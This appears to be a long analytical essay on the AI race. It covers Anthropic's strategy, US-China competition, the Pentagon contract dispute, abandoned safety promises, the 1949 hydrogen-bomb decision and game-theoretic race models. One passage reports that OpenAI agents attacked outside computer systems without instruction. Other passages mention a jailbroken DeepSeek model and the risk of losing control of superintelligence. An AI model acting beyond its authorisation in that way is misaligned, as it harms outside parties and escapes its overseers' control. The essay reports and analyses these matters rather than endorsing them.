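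Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. According to an analysis from Fudan University, they worried that commercialisation would overshadow safety. Amodei has usually put it more gently, saying that it is better to pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else's. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic aimed "to lead by example" in making AI safer and more controllable (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He described it as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit.

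Anthropic showed some restraint in 2022, when it held back an early version of its model Claude, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the competition sped up anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and a year later it advertised a model that beat OpenAI's best on common tests.

Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. People who leave a company know it from the inside, so their distrust deserves more weight than one government's suspicion of another. But they may also want control or a larger share of the profits. Even when they are right about the old company, the new one may not be more careful, and it adds another builder to the race. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded to be safer than the leading company of the time, and they now lead the field.

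### Amodei's case for building

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had looked for a "middle way" by building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting companies to compete on safety. Amodei now also wanted the whole industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer without being told to.

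Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained why he thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in it. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how people build it. A careful company can publish its safety methods for others to use, and its good practices attract staff, which pushes competitors to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

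He calls this the "Race to the Top" and concedes that it has a drawback. It works best for a company in the lead, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up everyone else. Suppose that without Anthropic the other companies would create 20 units of risk. Copying Anthropic's methods cuts this to 15, but the faster pace raises it to 18, and Anthropic's own models add 3. The total is 21, so the world is slightly worse off, even though Anthropic is the safest company and has made every other company safer. If the faster pace had added only 1 unit, the total would be 19 and Amodei would be right. Nobody has measured these quantities, and his recruiting story bears only on how much risk falls when other companies copy Anthropic.

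There is better evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written one without Anthropic's example.

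The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting idea and supports much of the legislation Amodei proposes. His main objection is that Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic is drawing other companies into a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and offering in return a standard that would not protect anyone. He adds that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely at all. Amodei could answer that a low standard companies follow is better than a strict one they ignore, but the low standard helps only if it is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

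Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." The rival in this argument is the Chinese government rather than OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had a better safety record than OpenAI, that would not be evidence that the US government would use powerful AI better than the Chinese government, and Anthropic would have only limited influence over how the US government used it.

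### What Americans and Chinese claim

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets out the case against China. The company argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that democratically elected governments should have this responsibility. Past dictators needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Powerful AI could do this work instead, so a government could repress its people on a much larger scale.

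The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. Democracies use that time to set the rules, and China has more reason to negotiate about safety. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and Beijing adopts them faster. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

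The evidence of repression is strong. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and mass data collection to control Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, where the UN human rights office found in 2022 that China may have committed crimes against humanity. On safety, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The testers had an interest in the result, but DeepSeek has published the model, so anyone can repeat the test.

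All of this supports the threat premise much more than the merit premise. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also questions the timing. Armies and businesses have to reorganise before a new technology makes them much stronger, and with AI this could take ten years or more. If so, a lead of one or two years in 2028 would matter far less than Anthropic thinks.

American officials mostly don't address whether the United States is better than its rivals. When reporters asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that losing the lead would be a national security threat (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Neither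 explained in these remarks what the United States would do with its lead that China would not, an explanation that Brazilians or Indonesians might need to hear, though patriotic Americans may not.

In October 2023, China's government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that people should always remain in control of it. It calls for a larger voice for developing countries and opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. China does not ask the world to trust it with a lead over everyone else, so its official claim is more modest than Anthropic's. The claim is also convenient, because China is behind and would gain from rules against holding others back.

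The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, answered Amodei along these lines. In the same article, Chen, a reporter, argued that "crowning a winner" would not make the shared risks of AI disappear. She quoted Xin Qiang, a professor at Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, added that fear-mongering and vicious competition serve no one's interest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrongly attributed other criticism from the newspaper to Xi Jinping.

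The state newspaper China Daily said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In August, a social media account that often signals official thinking said all parties should decide together what is a real security threat and what is only competition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

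The Chinese writers are right that a lead in AI does not protect whoever holds it from accidents, or from models that criminals can copy. But they do not mention Xinjiang, or China's 2023 rules requiring AI services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". There is some evidence that Chinese interest in safety goes beyond statements. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe a network of influential experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But they found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem equipped to test models at home.

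Some Chinese engineers distrust American companies much as Altman once distrusted Google. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it to everyone openly and cheaply. He expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He says that other companies would build the same models even if he slowed down, and that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

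Liu and Amodei can't both be right about who should lead, but each has a reasonable worry about the other. Amodei fears a government that could take over DeepSeek's work, and Liu fears a company that could charge whatever it likes. DeepSeek publishes its models, which spreads power more widely but, as Anthropic points out, also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

### Whether democracies are safer holders

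Most people who say the United States should lead in AI base their case on its political system rather than on the character of its present leaders. They argue that elected leaders can lose office, courts can stop them and newspapers can expose them, so they have more reason than a dictator to avoid abuses.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine. He argued that such a government hears about hunger early and expects to lose votes if it does nothing. India has had no such famine since independence in 1947. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1959 and 1961 while local officials, afraid of their superiors, reported excellent harvests. A government that punishes people for reporting bad news might also be slow to learn that an AI system is dangerous.

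Democracies also rarely if ever fight wars against each other, which political scientists call the democratic peace. Immanuel Kant predicted something similar in 1795, reasoning that citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to start one. The American scholar Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983. Others have added that democracies are used to compromise and that their open debates help foreigners judge their intentions. If these explanations are right, democracies such as France and Japan have less to fear from a powerful America than from an equally powerful dictatorship.

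The democratic peace does not extend to countries that aren't democracies, however. Doyle himself found that liberal states are often aggressive towards governments they consider illegitimate, and democracies have fought autocracies many times. China is an autocracy, so the democratic peace gives its leaders no reason to feel safe. The CIA also secretly helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

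Secrecy weakens democratic control at home too. When Harry Truman was a senator investigating waste in wartime spending, the secretary of war asked him to leave the atomic bomb project alone, and he received a full briefing only after he became president. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, showed that it was collecting their phone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015. Defenders of democracy can fairly say that the press, a court and Congress corrected the abuse, but the programme had run for more than a decade, and these institutions could do little about it until someone broke the law to reveal it.

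Another difficulty is that voters protect themselves first. Some three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 under British rule. Britain was a democracy, but the people of Bengal could not vote its government out. Suppose an unchecked holder of powerful AI would do 20 units of harm to its own people and 20 to everyone else. If elections and courts cut the first figure to 5 and leave the second alone, the democratic holder is better for the world overall, with total harm of 25 instead of 40, but no better for foreigners. In reality, democratic institutions give foreigners some protection too. American protesters helped end the war in Vietnam, for example, and allied governments can object in public. But the protection is much weaker for people who can't vote, and weakest for those the voters regard as enemies.

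Anthropic's statements show the same limit. Its mission concerns humanity as a whole, but Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America’s national security first". Anthropic had by then barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, from using its models. According to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a Chinese opinion piece (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the American government demanded in June 2026 that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Wang and Zhang write that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and took the models offline everywhere, so for that period, at least, people in friendly democracies had no more access to them than people in China.

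Critics on the American left make a harsher version of this objection. A writer in Current Affairs complains that Amodei explains the terrible power AI would give its owners, then helps give that power to the American military under a president who has just invaded another country. Repressive governments are also not always aggressive abroad. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States has fought several. But a weaker country may avoid war because it would lose, and China has repeatedly threatened to use force against Taiwan.

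The democratic argument therefore gives Americans good reason to want their own government to hold the technology, and gives citizens of allied democracies a weaker reason to want the same. It gives the Chinese government no such reason, so it is unlikely to persuade Beijing to accept an American lead.

Amodei doesn't assume that an elected government will always behave well. According to saanyaojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei published an essay in June proposing limits on how the state could use AI against its own citizens, including restrictions on autonomous weapons at home and stronger privacy laws. His company had already had a serious quarrel with the government over similar limits.

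### The quarrel with the defence department

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department in July 2025, and its models ran on classified networks. The contract barred the department from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

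In a public statement the day before the deadline, Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He wrote that AI was vital for defending democracies and that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He also worried that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

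Department officials replied that they did not want to do either. They said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and a private company should not decide how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. Their point about authority has some force, since Anthropic argued in its May paper that democratically elected governments should be responsible for AI, and an elected government was telling it to drop its conditions. But a supplier can also legally refuse terms it dislikes, and the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

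On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Fudan University's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* reports that Hegseth supported him, saying the department needed "full and unrestricted access" for all lawful purposes. It also reports that the Pentagon then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that an adversary might use for sabotage. It is hard to see how a company could be a danger to the armed forces and also so useful that they needed unrestricted access to its technology.

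Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate version of the designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said the agreement ruled out the same two uses. Critics doubted this, and a few days later OpenAI added clearer language against surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI could argue that it had obtained similar protections without a dispute. It had also shown that the department could replace a supplier that refused, which made Anthropic's refusal less effective.

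The episode both supports and weakens the merit premise. Anthropic gave up government business and risked much more over two limits it thought important, which is far better evidence of its sincerity than any founding statement. A Chinese company could hardly have defied its defence ministry in public and then won a ruling against it. But the American government tried to punish a company for insisting on restraint, and a future government might succeed. The surveillance limit also covered only Americans. Amodei's statement supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so Anthropic was not objecting to such surveillance of Germans, for example.

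### Promises that changed

Even a builder that begins with good intentions has to keep them for as long as the technology is dangerous. If the chance that it abandons an important promise is $d$ each year, the chance that the promise survives $n$ years is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If the chance that a promise fails in any given year, $d$, is 5 per cent, the promise has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty. The AI companies' record since 2015 suggests that $d$ may be higher than 5 per cent.

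| Original promise | Later change | Main reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: a nonprofit with no need to make money for investors | A for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019, and no cap from 2025 | Training advanced AI needs far more capital than donors will give. |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Dropped in February 2025 | Competition has grown, and democracies should lead in AI. |
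| OpenAI's usage rules: no "military and warfare" uses | Dropped in January 2024 | Some national security work fits its mission. |
| Anthropic, 2023: a pause in training if it lacks the required safeguards | Dropped in February 2026 | Stopping alone would leave less careful companies in front. |

OpenAI's 2019 arrangement capped what its first investors could earn at 100 times their money. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

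In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and others objected, and the company changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the version completed in October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the directors of a new public benefit corporation and owns about 26 per cent of it. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

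Defenders can say that OpenAI kept the most important part of its promise, since a charity still appoints the board and now has a stake worth more than $100 billion, and that a poor nonprofit would have had no influence on how anyone built AI. Critics reply that investors with uncapped returns will press for growth, and that after 2023 few directors will want to dismiss a popular chief executive. In a 2017 diary entry disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, Brockman wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed it three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. Both can be true, and even if every founder was sincere in 2015, their promise soon became too expensive to keep.

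Anthropic addressed this problem in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy by promising to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in the version published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was clearly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

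The company gave three reasons for replacing its old rule. It argued that if a careful developer stopped and others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Its scientists had also found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. And some of the planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments, were probably beyond any company without government help, and little had come. The company promised instead to publish a plan for reducing the risks of its models and regular reports on those risks.

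These are serious reasons, and Anthropic changed the policy openly rather than quietly ignoring it. A company that comes to believe a promise would do harm should probably not keep it. But the first reason applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors that might not stop. The new wording also excludes a close race, which is when the promise mattered most because a company is then most tempted to continue. The pause rule, which was a reason to trust Anthropic in 2023, lasted less than two and a half years.

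Three days after it dropped the pause rule, Anthropic let the defence department's deadline pass. It gave up a central safety promise and kept two others in the same week, so neither event is a good guide to its overall conduct. Keeping the pause rule might have meant falling behind permanently, while refusing the department meant losing one large customer and winning a good deal of public sympathy. An outsider might expect Anthropic to keep a limit that costs it money more reliably than one that could put it behind its rivals.

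Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". thezvi doubts that the company would notice, or that it would act if it did. Anthropic's leaders would have to reach that conclusion about their own life's work while under pressure from investors and competitors, and since February no unconditional rule has obliged them to act on it. Amodei seems to recognise the difficulty, because in the same essay he asks Congress for laws binding every company and says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

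## Whether building first makes the world safer

A government can be right that its rival will build a weapon, that the rival is dangerous and that its own intentions are good, and still make everyone less safe by building the weapon, because the net effect also depends on how the rival responds and how much caution both sides give up to save time. Before they decide, governments rarely examine whether building first would make the world safer. The American debate about the hydrogen bomb in 1949 was an exception, and historians now know enough about the Soviet programme to judge the arguments.

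### The decision on the hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, called the "Super" in the programme, would use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion by fusing light atoms. All eight members who attended the advisory committee's meeting, including its chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the proposal.

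The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. But its members objected that the bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, that designers could make it larger almost without limit, and that nobody could use it without killing huge numbers of civilians. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced."

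The six also answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They said an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that if the Soviets ever used the bomb, the United States could reply about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the notation used earlier, they argued that even if the rival would build the weapon whatever the United States did, $R$, the expected harm if the rival alone had it, was not much larger than $B$, the expected harm if both had it. They thought the Soviets might well need more than a decade, but the Soviets took six years.

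Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, called the weapon evil "in any light" but proposed a different kind of restraint. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a violator's test from a distance, without inspectors. A conditional pledge gives a rival some reason to hold back, which an unconditional promise doesn't. Oppenheimer may have seen this later. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said at his 1954 security clearance hearing that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He then had to admit that he had signed a statement containing the word "never".

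The eight recommended building more atomic bombs, adapting some for the battlefield, and continuing research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

Supporters of the Super, led by the physicist Edward Teller, said that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was only a matter of time, and that a country that chose not to have one would become a second-class power at best. The commissioners disagreed among themselves, and wrote in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that they could not settle the question within the commission. Truman settled it on 31 January 1950 by ordering the work to go ahead. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) quotes the opening of his public statement, in which he referred to his responsibility as commander in chief. By one official's later account,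 he had asked his advisers only whether the Russians could do it, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. If the account is accurate, Truman considered the inevitability of a Soviet bomb reason enough to build an American one.

### What waiting would have cost

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He began with the order in which the two countries tested their bombs.

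| Date | Country | What it tested | Megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb, far too bulky to use as a weapon | 10 |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that got part of its force from fusion | about 0.4 |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that engineers could adapt for aircraft | 15 |
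| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | about 1.5 |

York put the 1955 bomb's yield at a few megatons. Wellerstein (2014), in *Sakharov’s turning point*, explains that its designers meant it to yield 3 megatons but set it off at half strength, partly to reduce the fallout.

Defenders of Truman's decision have often argued that any delay in 1950 would have let the Soviets win, since they tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the Mike test. York replied that the Soviet device was not a true hydrogen bomb, because its designers could not have scaled it up without limit. It was probably less powerful than King, which used no fusion. The Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb three years after Mike.

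He then imagined two alternative histories in which the United States leaves the Super alone but follows the rest of the committee's advice, while the Soviet Union continues its own work. In the worse one, the Soviets test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. But the Americans would have detected the August 1953 test, recognised the fusion in it and started a crash programme. Mike had taken nearly three years from Truman's order. York thought that faster computers and the results of the boosting research would have let the Americans work at least as quickly this time, and test their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. At worst, the Soviets would have been a few months ahead. That would have mattered little, because a country needs several years after a first test to build a large stock of weapons. The United States also had more than 2,000 atomic bombs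 by 1955, when the Soviet Union had about 200.

York thought it more likely that without the Mike test, the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958. They learned from Mike that a much better design existed, and the test's fallout may have contained clues to that design. On this timeline, the Americans would still have come first after starting three years late. York also saw a chance, though much less than even, that a delay would have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who might have agreed not to build the weapon.

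Whether the Mike test helped the Soviets is the least certain part of this. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet bomb, recalled that a colleague collected fresh snow to look for Mike's fallout, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. Klaus Fuchs had also given Moscow early American ideas about fusion. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* calls Sakharov's description of how the decisive design arose "really puzzling". York's worse case holds either way, because it assumes the Soviets would have succeeded on the date they actually did.

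Sakharov thought the committee had been naive about Moscow. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them from developing it. They would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, he wrote, and pressed on either way. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and did not sit in Stalin's meetings, so this is partly a guess. But he had been working on the problem since 1948, well before Truman's decision, which supports his account of the programme.

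York had already assumed that Moscow would carry on, and he still concluded that abstaining would have been nearly as safe. Sakharov therefore does not refute York, though people sometimes cite him as if he did. He does make an agreement in 1950 look very unlikely. If both men were right, the inevitability premise was true of the hydrogen bomb, but the net-effect premise was still doubtful.

Truman's defenders can more convincingly reply that York had the benefit of hindsight. Nobody in Washington knew in 1950 that the Soviets would take until 1955, and a president may reasonably guard against a bad surprise. Still, the committee's main argument, that atomic bombs could already deter a Soviet attack, did not depend on how long the Soviets took.

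### Putting numbers on the choice

A government could be right on the first three premises and wrong on the fourth, as in this invented example. If the government abstains, the rival builds the technology with probability $p$, and a catastrophe then follows with probability 0.4. If the government builds, the rival competes. The government wins with probability 0.7, and the chance of catastrophe is then 0.2. If the rival wins, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 because it has had to hurry.

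The risk from building is

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.29$$

and the risk from abstaining is $0.4p$. Building is therefore safer only if

$$p > \frac{0.29}{0.4} \approx 0.73$$

| Number | What it measures | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | The chance that the rival builds if we abstain | Inevitability |
| 0.4 | The danger if an unhurried rival has the technology | Threat |
| 0.2 | The danger if we have it | Merit |
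| 0.7 and 0.5 | Our chance of winning, and the danger if a hurried rival wins | Net effect |

If $p$ is 0.7, officials can truthfully say that the rival will probably build and would be twice as dangerous as they are. But the risk is still slightly higher if the officials build (29 per cent) than if they abstain (28 per cent).

The result depends heavily on the numbers that officials discuss least. If the race makes the government careless too, raising its own risk from 0.2 to 0.3, building is safer only when $p$ is above 0.9. If its chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.7, $p$ has to be above about 0.88. Even when the rival is certain to build, staying out is safer for a government with less than a one-in-three chance of winning. The example leaves out other things a government could do if it stayed out, such as negotiate.

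It also treats all catastrophes as equal. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes an American government deciding whether to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). The government estimates a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of the system, which could kill everyone. If it abstains, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival as a state will build, because it sees building as half as risky as abstaining.

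Someone who thinks extinction is worse than Chinese domination gets a different answer. If domination is a third as bad as extinction, and China has the same 10 per cent chance of losing control, abstaining has an expected harm of $0.2 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.08$, compared with 0.10 for building. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the race against Germany, took this view when discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

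### Why careful groups take more risks in a race

The higher figure for a hurried winner is based on the assumption that competition reduces care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level, $c$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

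Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by $d$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can expect $s(1-e)$ from losing. It could also overtake by choosing a safety level just below $s-d$, and would then expect almost $s-d$. Overtaking is attractive if

$$s - d > s(1-e), \quad \text{that is, } s > \frac{d}{e}$$

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most $d/e$, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

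The race can end badly even if neither team is wicked. The danger comes from a small lead and from each side's belief that the other's victory would be intolerable, which the threat premise encourages. Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps more than skill. They were surprised to find that information about rivals' progress increased it too, because a leader that knows exactly how close its rival is also knows how few precautions it can take and still win.

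The model simplifies by assuming that teams know how much risk they are taking, that all safety work slows them down, and that nobody can regulate them or negotiate an agreement. In practice, some safety work helps a company, since customers want software that does what they ask. The model explains how a race can make teams less cautious, but it can't be used to determine whether the real risk is 5 per cent or 70 per cent.

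Good intentions can fail even without a race. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Imagine that five well-meaning groups can each release a dangerous technology, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

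Each of the five groups is right nine times out of ten, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If release required three of the five to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1 per cent. This problem is weaker when groups share the same evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes.

This applies to a new company that enters the field because it expects to be more careful. With four groups the chance of a mistaken release is 34 per cent, and a fifth that is just as careful as the others adds about 7 percentage points. To offset that, the new company would have to improve everyone's judgement, its own included, until each group's error rate fell from 10 to about 8 per cent. When Amodei argues that other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods, he is in effect claiming that they have improved by at least that much.

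### A lead that buys time

Many people who worry about AI safety still want their own side to be ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on making its AI safe while its rival is still behind. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A larger lead also allows the leader to be safer in the race model.

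Two further arguments support him. Researchers may need very capable AI systems to learn how to control them, and those systems may eventually do much of the safety research. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down that research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away at the ordinary pace and 12 months away in a race. A country that races, wins and then pauses for six months gets 18 months for safety research, instead of the 24 it could have had by not racing. A country that was already far ahead without racing would not lose this time, so Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger for such a country.

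They also point out that tests for dangerous behaviour are useful only if the developer can stop when a model fails them. Some dangers need laws, public debate or agreements between governments, which faster computers do little to speed up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall. They argue that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on China not attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and then either accepting American terms or being easy to disarm. The plan also relies on an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that a monopoly could tempt American leaders to become dictators at home.

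The United States has had a lead like this before. It was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but it meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. For three years after the Mike test, the United States alone had the hydrogen bomb, and again no agreement followed. Stalin may have been impossible to bargain with, but he also had little reason to sign terms that would have left him permanently behind. China's leaders might react to an American lead the same way.

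### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions of the case for racing and use them to argue against racing. They suppose that ASI would let its first owner overpower every other country, even those with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

If that is true, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. It might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. It might not attack if the Americans hid the project, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Or it might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time to spare for safety. Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the system and erasing the American lead, but it would also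 make an attack more tempting.

A decisive advantage would also require a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump gives the developers the least time to learn how to control the system.

This is a strong reply to anyone who is sure that the first ASI would rule the world, but it need not apply to a less certain official. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a decisive advantage and that Beijing considers the idea science fiction, she has some reason to build and little reason to expect an attack. The "Triple Risk" paper concedes that governments may think this way and that they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over software, but it adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

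Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt that Jervis described. Their illustration gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If $s$ now stands for the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

$$10s > 2s + (1-s), \quad \text{that is, } s > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

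On these numbers, a government needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, compared with two-thirds in the earlier two-state example, so even weak inspections would be enough. But a score of 0 seems too mild for a country at the mercy of an enemy that can defeat its whole nuclear force. If that outcome is scored at −100 and the other scores stay the same, a government has to be about 93 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race might end in war or extinction, so racing should also get a very low score. The disagreement is therefore about how much worse it is to lose to a rival that races alone than to race against it.

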